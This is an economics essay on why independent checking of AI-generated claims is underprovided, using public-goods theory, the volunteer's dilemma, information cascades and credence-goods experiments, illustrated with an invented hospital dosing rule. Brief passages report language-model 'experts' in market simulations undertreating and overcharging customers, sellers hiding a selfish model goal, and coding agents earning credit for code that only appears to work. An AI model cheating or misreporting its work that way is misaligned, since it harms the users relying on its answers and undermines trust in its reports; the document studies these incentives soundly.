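# Independent verification capacity as an underprovided public good

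## What it means to check a claim, and why checking is a public good

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a claim is true from evidence that does not depend on whoever made the claim. Auditors do this for company accounts, and scientists do it by repeating one another's experiments. Verification capacity is the lasting stock of people, skills, instruments, data and organisations that makes this work possible. AI systems now produce claims cheaply and in bulk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats human checking as the limit on what AI can deliver.

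Suppose an AI system recommends a dosing rule to 40 hospitals, under which patients with weak kidneys get a lower first dose of a certain antibiotic. The rule rests on the claim that these patients will recover at least as often on the lower dose and suffer less harm from the drug. All 40 hospitals will rely on that claim, though none of them derived it. Real hospitals are close to this position. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 41% of US hospitals in a 2025 survey used predictive AI to recommend treatments.

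A checker would first have to settle what the rule asserts (how weak are "weak kidneys", and by which blood test?) and only then look at studies and patient records. The first step is easy to skip, even where the rest of the work is automatic. Software can now certify every line of a mathematical proof, but the certificate doesn't show whether the formal statement means what readers think it means. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes a dispute over a machine-generated counterexample to a conjecture. Four weeks of argument led to a critique, a rebuttal and an inquiry into the critic's background, but as far as the public record showed, no qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

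### The check, the result and the capacity

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount left for others, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it. A public good, such as national defence, has both properties, while a private good, such as a grain of rice, has neither. A good that is non-rival but excludable, such as a film in a cinema, is a club good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces non-rivalry to Paul Samuelson's 1954 work and excludability to Richard Musgrave's 1959 work.

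By these definitions, the work of checking the dosing rule once is mostly a private good. The pharmacologist who spends March on this rule cannot spend that month on another, and the team works for whoever hires it. Some of what the team finds may also be useful only to the client. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The alarm threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital cannot take its own threshold from a study done elsewhere.

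The result of the check is different. Once a checker finds that the rule underdoses patients over 80, forty hospitals can use that finding as easily as one. Whether others can be kept from reading it depends on what the checker does with it. Publishing the result makes it a public good. Selling it to subscribers makes it a club good and leaves some hospitals in error, even though telling them would cost almost nothing. A company that finds the flaw and files it away keeps the finding private. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen often, because records of rare failures give firms a competitive advantage, and they expect other firms to repeat the same errors as a result.

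Capacity is only partly a public good. A team's working hours are rival, and its owner can turn clients away. When claims arrive faster than reviewers can resolve them, the unresolved ones pile up, which *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) calls "verification debt". But a competent team also helps hospitals that never hire it, because a software vendor who knows that somebody could test the dosing rule has reason to be careful with it. Capacity becomes a club good when only members may use it, and a private good when it sits inside a single vendor or hospital chain. In late 2024 the Coalition for Health AI, a body of more than 3,000 health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, was setting up shared "assurance labs" to validate hospital AI, as Axios reported in *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). Whether such a lab is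 a public, club or private good would depend on who may request a test and whether the lab publishes the result.

In the strict sense, then, the term "public good" fits published results and the discipline that verification capacity imposes on claimants, but it poorly describes the labour of checking. Yet somebody has to pay for that labour to get the results and the discipline.

### How much checking is enough

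An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on anyone other than the decision-maker. A hospital that commissions a check and publishes the result creates a large positive externality for the other 39 hospitals.

Suppose a thorough check of the dosing rule costs $200,000 and is worth $20,000 to each hospital in avoided harm (the figures, like the rule, are invented). Together the hospitals would gain $800,000, but no single hospital would pay $200,000 for a $20,000 benefit. An all-or-nothing purchase like this is efficient if the total that all users would pay exceeds its cost. Here the total exceeds the cost by $600,000.

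Most checks can be more or less thorough, and for those the rule is Samuelson's condition: supply the good up to the point where everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal the marginal cost. In symbols, for n users and an amount of checking q,

MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + … + MBₙ(q) = MC(q),

where MBᵢ(q) is what a little more checking is worth to user i and MC(q) is what that little more costs. For an ordinary good each buyer compares the price with his or her own benefit alone. The benefits add up for a public good because everyone consumes the same unit. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had both reached the condition before Samuelson.

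The $200,000 check might come in four stages of $50,000, with a fifth on offer:

| Stage, at $50,000 each | Worth to one hospital | Worth to all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the cited studies and redo the dose arithmetic | $9,000 | $360,000 |
| Test the rule on past patients at one hospital | $6,000 | $240,000 |
| Test it on past patients at five more | $3,500 | $140,000 |
| Follow new patients for six months | $1,500 | $60,000 |
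| Have another team repeat the whole exercise | $1,000 | $40,000 |

Four stages meet Samuelson's condition, but the fifth does not because it costs $50,000 and returns $40,000. A hospital deciding alone would not pay even for the rereading.

If all 40 hospitals split the bill, each pays $5,000 and comes out $15,000 ahead. A hospital that stays out while the others pay comes out $20,000 ahead. This is free-riding, which means enjoying a good that others paid for without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates the case where a good exists but lacks funds from the case where nobody produces it at all. In the second case the problem can be hard to see, because there is no good for anyone to free-ride on and a dosing rule that nobody has checked looks like any other.

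How much checking gets bought depends on who owns the hospitals. A chain that owned 12 of the 40 hospitals would value the first two stages at $108,000 and $72,000 and buy both. It would decline the third, which is worth $42,000 to the chain but $140,000 to all 40 hospitals together. The hospitals would get some checking, but less than they would want as a group.

Survey evidence from US hospitals is consistent with this. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites figures showing that, among hospitals that use predictive models, 61% evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44% looked for bias. The Association of Health Care Journalists reported in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) that evaluation was more common in hospitals that belonged to multi-hospital systems, had high operating margins or had built their own models. Paige Nong and colleagues,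 the researchers behind the survey, suggested that hospitals skip evaluation for reasons including cost, missing technical skills and the lack of any financial incentive. Multi-hospital systems also have more money and more statisticians, so the pattern cannot show that they evaluate more because their hospitals share the benefit.

Bergstrom stresses that how much people will pay for a public good generally depends on how much they have, so the efficient amount can shift with the distribution of income. A rural hospital with thin margins might offer only $2,000 for a check that protects its patients as well as any other hospital's. Adding up offers in dollars would then give too little weight to patients at the poorest hospitals.

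Recent economic models of AI produce the same shortfall in different ways. Catalini and colleagues model many firms that deploy AI agents and choose how much effort to spend on checking. The firms' combined effort makes checking easier for all of them by creating precedent, tools and shared knowledge of failures. A firm that bears only a fraction of the social cost of unchecked errors will add effort only until its marginal cost equals that fraction of the marginal harm avoided, whereas a planner would count the whole harm. In the dosing example, the comparable fraction for a single hospital is one fortieth. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, model readers who can pay to learn whether a piece of content is sound. More checking by readers makes the quality signals everyone sees more reliable, so the social benefit of a check equals the reader's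 private benefit plus the gain to others from better signals, for which the reader is not paid.

Both results are theoretical and depend on the assumption that benefits spill over. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives a counterexample in which owners of AI agents can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that stop a coding agent from getting credit for programs that only appear to work. If the amount of AI is held fixed, owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. When firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would even raise welfare. A common risk works against this result, because verification then also makes losses less likely. A firm testing its own agents for its own purposes may therefore need no encouragement, and the case for outside support rests on claims whose errors or corrections affect other people.

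### What "independent" requires

The sepsis tool is a real counterpart to the dosing rule. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An outside evaluation found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. AUROC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so random guessing would get 0.5. Wong and colleagues list possible reasons for the gap between the developer's results and those of outsiders. Those reasons show why a checker needs separate evidence, separate methods and no stake in the answer.

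Separate evidence means data that the claimant did not select or produce. Wong and colleagues suspect that the tool's first version generalised poorly, which a test on patients like those used to build it would not reveal. Even outside data can be influenced by the tool. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the second version identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. The tool's alerts may prompt those orders, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The researchers were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates did not change after hospitals switched versions.

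A checker's methods are separate if they do not repeat the claimant's mistakes. The first version of the tool used antibiotic orders as an input, even though a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection. The original comparison also relied on outcome labels that were not clinical. A second team that used new patients but the same labels could have reproduced the inflated figure. The same problem arises when one AI model checks another, since similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

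A checker with no stake gains nothing from either answer. This requirement is hard to meet in a field where the people who understand the products often helped build them. The KFF Health News article *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a comparison at Yale of six systems that warn when patients are about to deteriorate. The doctor who told reporters how much computing the comparison took had co-founded a company that supplied one of the six. Her account may be fair, but a hospital choosing among the products would still want the ranking to come from somebody else.

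A claimant with a stake can still be right. Epic reported AUROC values of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, and Wong and colleagues later found similar values, 0.82 to 0.92, across four health systems and 227,091 patient encounters. They also found that staff would have to handle or silence roughly 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. That workload matters a great deal to nurses, and an AUROC does not measure it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but nobody had yet reported an outside test of it across several institutions, so those hospitals had little means of knowing that the claim they relied on was sound.

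### Why capacity is harder to sustain than a single check

A buyer with a question can commission a single check with a set price and end date, but the capacity to carry it out has to exist already. Training a clinical statistician takes years, and so can negotiating access to patient records at several hospitals. Wong had already led an outside validation of the first sepsis tool in 2021, and that kind of experience carries over to the next test only if the people stay in the work. A hospital group that disbands its team in a quiet year can't get it back the following spring. Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that builds up through practice and depreciates without it.

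The economist Burton Weisbrod (1964) described services, such as hospitals and urban transit, that people use rarely and unpredictably and that are expensive or impossible to expand again after a shutdown. Many people value having the option to use them without ever paying a fee, so fees from users can fall short of what the service is worth, and a private owner may close it.

Uncertainty makes the budget harder to defend. Suppose the 40 hospitals keep a standing team for $1 million a year, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that it catches an error that would have cost the hospitals $20 million in total (these figures are also invented). The team is worth $2 million a year on average, twice its cost. But there is a 59% chance that it catches nothing in a five-year budget period, and its accounts are then hard to tell from those of an ineffective team.

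If a funder asks the hospitals what the team is worth to them, they have reason to understate it, because whoever admits to wanting a shared good may have to pay for it. Samuelson wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", in a passage quoted in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017). A hospital knows what a single check is worth to it, even if it hides the figure, but to value the capacity to check claims, even an honest hospital would have to guess how many bad claims it will receive and how many of those its own staff would miss.

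## Why people leave checking to others

A hospital that would gain $20,000 from a $200,000 check has good reason not to buy it. But many checks are much cheaper. Suppose a pharmacist could catch the worst errors in the dosing rule by spending a few weeks going through the cited studies, at a cost of $10,000. Any of the 40 hospitals would pay for that if it were the rule's only user. Since they all use the rule, each has a reason to wait for one of the other 39 to pay.

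### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of standoff as a game. Each of n players decides, without knowing the others' choices, whether to pay a cost c. If at least one pays, all of them receive a benefit b, which is larger than c; otherwise, they get nothing. A hospital should save its money if it knows another will check, but go ahead if it knows no other will.

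An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no hospital can do better by changing only its own choice. In one kind of equilibrium, exactly one hospital checks and the rest rely on it. There are 40 of these, one for each hospital that could do the checking, and hospitals that don't confer cannot tell which to play. If the hospitals are alike and reason alike, the natural prediction is the equilibrium in which they all check with the same probability.

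Let q be the probability that a hospital abstains. A hospital that checks gets b − c for certain. A hospital that abstains gets b unless the other n − 1 all abstain too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Hospitals will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).

So qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and each hospital abstains with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody checks is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). With c = $10,000 and b = $20,000, this gives:

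| Hospitals | Chance that a given hospital checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 40 | under 2% | 49% |

As expected, each hospital checks less often as the group grows. More surprisingly, the last column shows that a group of 40 hospitals is less likely to produce a check than a group of two. A hospital is indifferent between checking and not checking only when the chance that all the others abstain equals c/b, which is one half here, whether there is one other hospital or 39. The chance that at least one of the others checks is therefore also one half in either case, but in a larger group the hospital adds less to that chance because it is less likely to check itself.

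The hospitals also gain nothing from one another's presence, since each expects b − c, or $10,000, which it could get by always checking for itself. Together they expect $400,000, but they would get $790,000 if a rota assigned one of them to check.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a shared good and are less likely to obtain any. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) presents Diekmann's game as a simple model of this problem.

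### What experiments on group size found

People in laboratories do better than this. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, for a benefit of €10 and a cost of €5 or €8, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. In the group of about 100, 21% volunteered, although the prediction was below 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but there was only one group at each cost for the two largest sizes. Groups of three did worst, and only 41% of them had a volunteer when the cost was €8.

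In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often. *Application*, a textbook chapter that refits their data, puts the volunteer rate at 67% in pairs and 20% in groups of 12. At those rates, nobody volunteers in about 11% of pairs and 7% of groups of 12, whereas the equilibrium figures are 6% and 22%. Goeree and colleagues can account for the difference by adding some randomness to people's choices. A few people then volunteer even when it isn't in their interest, and a large group is more likely to include at least one of them.

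People also differ more than the simple model allows. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, had subjects watch another subject lose money until one of them paid to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders paid at once. In groups of two or four, people waited longer and were less likely to pay at all, yet the victim got help sooner and more often. About 30% of subjects never helped. If that share is typical, a lone bystander has a 30% chance of being someone who never helps, while the chance that all four members of a group are such people is less than 1%. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar pattern for gifts of money, with people giving less often when others could give too but the recipient ending up better off. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) shows in theory that if players are somewhat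 averse to unknown odds, large groups contain some who always volunteer and some who never do, and the good always gets provided.

The experiment closest to real checking took place on a German online job platform. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, paid more than 2,000 workers to rate online comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another batch, partly to judge the quality of the team's ratings. If at least one person volunteered, every member earned a bonus of €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. In a team of 300, more than 150 people offered to do a job that needed one. In a follow-up, the researchers told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among them, team size did matter, with 72% volunteering in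 teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30.

Diekmann's model therefore seems too pessimistic about large groups, at least for small tasks of obvious use. It is less clear how far this applies to checking. In these experiments, everybody knew that a task needed doing, anybody could do it, and it took a few euros or a few minutes. A hospital without a statistician cannot volunteer for a statistical check, and a hospital that has no doubts about the dosing rule doesn't know that a check is needed. Kopányi-Peuker also describes a study in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but roughly two-thirds of those did so at the last moment. Waiting like this does more damage outside the laboratory, because hospitals that wait for each other go on using the rule in the meantime.

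### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

In Diekmann's game, a checker loses nothing when others learn the result. Traders, however, profit from information only while others lack it, and their own trades reveal it.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market in which traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one that returns θ + ε. Anyone can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which pushes the price up, so the others can infer something about θ from the price without paying.

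Suppose the price revealed θ perfectly. Nobody would then pay to learn it, so the price would have no information to reveal, and the first trader to pay would have an advantage over everybody else. Neither situation can last. Grossman and Stiglitz avoid the contradiction by letting the supply of the risky asset vary at random, so that a high price may reflect a high θ or merely a short supply. Traders then pay for information until paying and not paying leave them equally well off. In the example that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, when some traders pay and others do not, the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals is

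R² = 1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/v,

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk and v is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If ac = 0.1 and v = 1, the price reveals 78%. Cheaper information makes the price more accurate, but as long as information costs something, the price must stay partly wrong to reward the people who correct it. The random variation in supply does not appear in the formula. When it grows, the price becomes harder to read, more traders pay to learn θ, and the two effects cancel.

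The reputation of a dosing rule works somewhat like a price. If it already reflected everything a check could find, no hospital would pay for a check, and soon there would be no checks to support the reputation. But a hospital has less incentive to check than a trader does. Traders who find an error can make money from everyone who has missed it, which is how short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, pay for their research. A hospital that finds an error protects its own patients but earns nothing from the mistakes of the other 39 hospitals. A flood of unreliable claims would make a hospital's own check somewhat more valuable to it, but there is no reason to expect enough extra checking to keep reputations as accurate as before.

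### Information cascades

Hospitals also learn by watching one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can entrench an error even when everybody reasons well. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model of "herd behaviour", published the same year.

Suppose the hospitals decide one after another whether to adopt the dosing rule, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Each also has weak evidence of its own, perhaps from a handful of patients, that points the right way 70% of the time.

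The first hospital follows its own evidence. The second can work out what that evidence was from the first hospital's decision. If its own evidence agrees, it makes the same decision; otherwise the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose both adopted the rule. The third hospital knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did, so it should adopt the rule even if its own patients did badly. But its decision then reveals nothing about its patients, so the fourth hospital is in the same position as the third, and so are the remaining 36. This is an information cascade, in which each hospital sensibly ignores its own evidence and copies the others.

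If p is the chance that a hospital's own evidence is right, the chance of ending up in a wrong cascade approaches

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

as more hospitals decide. For p = 0.7 that is 25%. If the 40 hospitals had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 1% of the time. There is also a 79% chance that the cascade begins right after the second decision, so most of the evidence never comes into play.

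In this version each hospital gets its evidence for free. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people imitate even more readily if they have to pay for their own evidence. The third hospital would have no reason to buy evidence it was going to ignore, or to maintain the expertise to interpret it. The survey also cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices over their own information, and cases of patients refusing good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

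Cascades are fragile, however. A list of 40 adopters may contain only two favourable judgements, with the other 38 hospitals relying on the evidence of those two. A single published test on past patients could then overturn the whole pattern. When hospitals publish their evidence as well as their decisions, unfavourable results accumulate and eventually correct the error.

### A model of AI-made content

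Zhang and Zhang study how readers' checking changes when AI makes poor content easy to produce. In their model, a platform first decides how strictly to moderate and what to promote. Producers then choose how much good and bad content to make. Readers see an imperfect signal of quality and decide whether to spend resources to learn the quality for certain.

The conclusion depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that AI can replace skilled labour in making low-quality content but can only assist it in making high-quality content. The second is that the signal improves when readers check content and worsens as low-quality content takes up more attention.

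Zhang and Zhang prove that this market has an equilibrium, which they call the "polluted information equilibrium", and argue that it is inefficient for three reasons. Readers are not rewarded for the benefit their checking brings to others, producers ignore the harm their bad content does, and the platform may profit from promoting that content. In their model, cheaper AI leads to more low-quality content and lower welfare. They call the equilibrium unique in their abstract, but their theorem shows only that at least one exists. This matters for policy because, if the same market could settle at either a high or a low rate of checking, a temporary subsidy might move it permanently from the low rate to the high one.

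Zhang and Zhang claim that cheaper AI cuts the cost of bad content more than that of good content, but they omit a necessary condition. The claim holds when AI is cheap enough relative to labour, but it can fail when AI is expensive. It could also fail if AI came to replace experts in careful work. Their model assumes that checking takes readers the same effort however cheap AI gets, so it leaves out any help that AI gives to checkers.

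Zhang and Zhang also ran a simulation, using parameters they chose rather than estimated from data. In the simulation, making checking easier for readers reduced the share of attention going to low-quality content from 77% to 61% and raised welfare by under 2%, but it also lowered their measure of trust from 0.31 to 0.24.

### When somebody checks anyway

Olson recognised an exception to his argument. If one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for all of it, the others can rely on that member. The chain with 12 hospitals would gain $240,000 from the whole $200,000 check and would buy it alone if it could not buy a smaller one. This works best when everybody can see who the large user is. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, a player with a large stake may not act. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that when all players know one another's costs, those with higher costs volunteer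 more in equilibrium. The players with the most to gain hold back because they expect the others to act. When costs are private, players with low costs relative to their benefits volunteer, which is the more intuitive result. Neither case helps much with a claim that an AI assistant makes to a million people separately, since none of them has a large stake. The assistant's developer has one, but it cannot provide an independent check.

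Some people would rather do the job themselves than leave it to others, whether out of curiosity, a sense of duty or a wish for credit. Bergstrom and colleagues gave most members of a group $10 and let any of them give up $1 or $4 to help the one person who had received nothing. Publicly naming the donors raised the share who volunteered at the first possible moment from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4. If each of the 40 hospitals had a 15% chance of employing such a person who could do the check, the chance that none of them did would be about 0.2%. A single easy check would therefore probably get done, but a thousand claims a month may not, because the same few people would have to examine all of them. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such people can solve the free-rider problem unless the task needs widespread participation.

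Liability can encourage or discourage checking, depending on what a court accepts as a defense. If each hospital had to show that it had examined the rule itself, it could not free-ride on another hospital's check. But all 40 hospitals would then buy the same $10,000 check, for $400,000 in total. If a hospital could defend itself by showing that its peers used the same rule, liability would encourage hospitals to follow one another in a cascade.

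A few checkers could be enough if their findings spread. Diekmann's game assumes that one check benefits everybody at once. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) instead models voters who benefit only if somebody in their own network finds evidence, and whose efforts can fail. Adding people can then either raise or lower the chance of success. For the hospitals, one check would be enough if the other 39 heard about it and could tell careful work from careless work. But the faster a finding spreads, the less anybody will pay for early access to it, which is the Grossman–Stiglitz problem again. A few checkers can therefore serve everybody most easily when their income does not depend on selling the results, as with a salaried public laboratory or an unpaid enthusiast.

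## Why users cannot judge the quality of AI answers

Buyers of expert work often can't tell whether it was done carefully, even years after paying for it. This gives sellers of AI answers a reason to skip checks their customers would gladly have paid for.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by looking, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists use the term for two slightly different cases. In the first, a driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. In the second, a buyer of organic eggs knows what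 she wants, but cannot tell from eating them whether she got it.

AI answers can be search goods, experience goods or credence goods. A generated picture is a search good, since the user sees at once whether it will do. A restaurant tip is an experience good, and so is a program that either runs or fails, although the program may also contain a security hole that nobody notices for years. A legal opinion that a contract clause is enforceable can be a credence good, because it is never tested if the parties don't go to court. If an AI recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and the patient recovers, the doctor still doesn't know whether the usual dose would have worked better.

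Users also cannot always see what an AI agent did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports finding three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent searched the mailbox, that the search returned three results and that the emails concern the deadline. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

### Three ways to cheat a customer

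Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out a standard model of such markets in 2006. A customer has either a small problem or a big one and doesn't know which. An expert diagnoses the problem, then supplies either a quick service, which solves only small problems, or a thorough one, which solves both but costs more to provide. For an AI service, the quick version might be a model's first answer, and the thorough one an answer that somebody has checked against the sources.

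The expert can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment: the customer needed a checked answer and got an unchecked one.
- Overtreatment: the expert sells an expensive check for a question that didn't need it.
- Overcharging: the expert bills for a check that never took place.

Customers who know more seem to suffer less from this. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

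The model has two remedies. Liability obliges the expert to solve the customer's problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability here means that the customer can see which service the expert supplied, but not whether it was the right one. This rules out overcharging. A log proving that an AI service ran a check would provide verifiability, and a duty to compensate users for wrong answers would provide something close to liability.

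In the 2011 experiment, big and small problems were equally likely, and a solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer. The quick service cost the expert 2 points and the thorough one 6. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. With neither remedy, a selfish expert always supplies the quick service and charges for the thorough one. The customer has an even chance of a solution, which is worth 5 points on average. Prices are in whole points, so the customer can pay at most 3 and still do better than by not trading. That leaves the expert a profit of 1 point, less than the 1.6 from not trading, so nobody trades.

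Liability fixes this, because a customer who is sure of a solution will pay up to 8. In theory, verifiability also works. An expert who charges 6 for the quick service and 10 for the thorough one makes 4 points on either, so the expert has no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers who follow this reasoning will trust the expert.

### What people did in the experiment

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students take part in this market for 16 rounds, under every combination of liability, verifiability, competition between sellers and a chance for them to build a reputation. The results below are for markets without competition or reputation.

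| Remedy | Customers who bought | Share of possible gains achieved | Big problems given the quick service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Ruled out |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Ruled out |

Behaviour departed from the theory in two ways. First, the market without remedies survived, partly because 27% of its sellers gave every customer the right service in all 16 rounds. Second, verifiability had almost no effect, because it depends on sellers charging the same markup for both services, which they did only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8. These prices would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest, but they also make the quick service twice as profitable as the thorough one.

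Competition and reputation did little to help. Competition cut prices by about two points and brought in more customers, but without either remedy the share of gains achieved stayed below 20%. More customers bought when sellers could build a reputation (63% instead of 45%), but undertreatment did not fall. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may even have made customers too trusting. Customers in the experiment remembered only their own dealings with a seller, though, and public reviews might have worked better.

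The students also had an advantage over many users of AI, because they could tell from their earnings after each round whether the expert had solved the problem. Somebody who relies on a mistaken legal opinion may never learn that it was wrong. Liability is also harder to apply in such cases, since a court has to establish that the service failed.

### Language models as experts and customers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used nearly the same market for a series of one-shot experiments in which four experts competed for four customers. In one set, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all eight roles. Erlei simulated 40 markets for each combination of rules and instructions. All the AI customers bought when there was liability, and none did without it, whether or not there was verifiability.

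The AI experts charged too much, and the AI customers expected them to cheat. That expectation was reasonable for experts told to maximise their own earnings, which always undertreated and overcharged when they could. Experts told to care about fairness or about everyone's total earnings were much more honest, but customers still stayed away because they couldn't see those instructions.

Human customers were more willing to take a risk. With neither remedy, about two-thirds of them bought from human experts, but only 44% to 50% bought from AI experts. Under liability, 77% or 78% bought from each. In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. With neither remedy, showing customers the chosen goal raised the market's total income from about half of the maximum to 74%. But experts earned most when the model's goal was selfish and hidden from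 customers. A real seller would therefore be tempted to announce one goal and program another, which the experiment did not allow.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One-shot markets without liability mostly failed again. The main exception was markets where experts were told to maximise total earnings, and these experts attracted customers by charging less than their costs. When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers were soon buying, but experts without instructions to care about others kept cheating nearly every time. Customers focused on prices and gave little weight to the incentives those prices created for the expert.

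Letting customers recognise individual experts had no consistent effect in these repeated markets. It raised the customers' combined income from $103 to $184 when experts had no stated goal, but cut it from $160 to $55 when experts were told to be selfish, which is less than the $102 customers would have made by never buying. Newer models may behave differently, but the simulations give little support to the hope that AI customers will keep AI experts honest by shopping around.

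### The market for lemons

George Akerlof showed in 1970 that sellers of good products can leave a market when buyers cannot tell those products from bad ones, which he called lemons. Buyers will pay only what an average product is worth. If good products cost more than that to make, their sellers leave. The average then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more good sellers leave.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose in such a market for AI. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, participants could rely on themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and a new set appeared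 after every decision.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the lemons also had high scores. A smaller group, choosing among nine lemons and one good system, saw a second label for data quality, and the two labels together identified the good system with certainty.

People who saw only names learned little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. The accuracy label did not change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better. With the label, people made about 1.2 more correct decisions in ten when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, which is unsurprising because three of the four systems with high scores were then lemons. Participants with full information did much better,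 but they used the AI for only 58% of decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right nine times in ten.

The study shows that a rough quality label can help buyers, but that even with a perfect label, they sometimes don't use a good product when they should. Because prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, the study cannot show whether good suppliers would leave a real market.

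### Why sellers skip the check

Suppose a hospital buys AI answers about drug interactions, and a right answer is worth $100 more than a wrong one (all figures here are invented). Unchecked answers are wrong 20% of the time and checked ones 5%, so a check adds $15 of value. It costs $5. If hospitals could recognise checked answers, they would pay up to $15 more for them, and sellers would check. If they can't, all answers sell for the same price, and a seller who checks earns $5 less on each one. Hospitals come to expect unchecked answers and pay accordingly, and nobody gets the $10 net gain that each check would have produced.

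This problem is separate from free-riding. It would arise even if each answer mattered to only one hospital and that hospital was willing to pay the full cost of checking it.

### When reputation is enough

Repeat business can give the seller a reason to check. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from AI models, may check them in private, and resell them. A customer who gets a hallucination, meaning a confident but false answer, leaves for good. Checking pays for the firm if

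c ≤ δ(h₀ − h₁)V,

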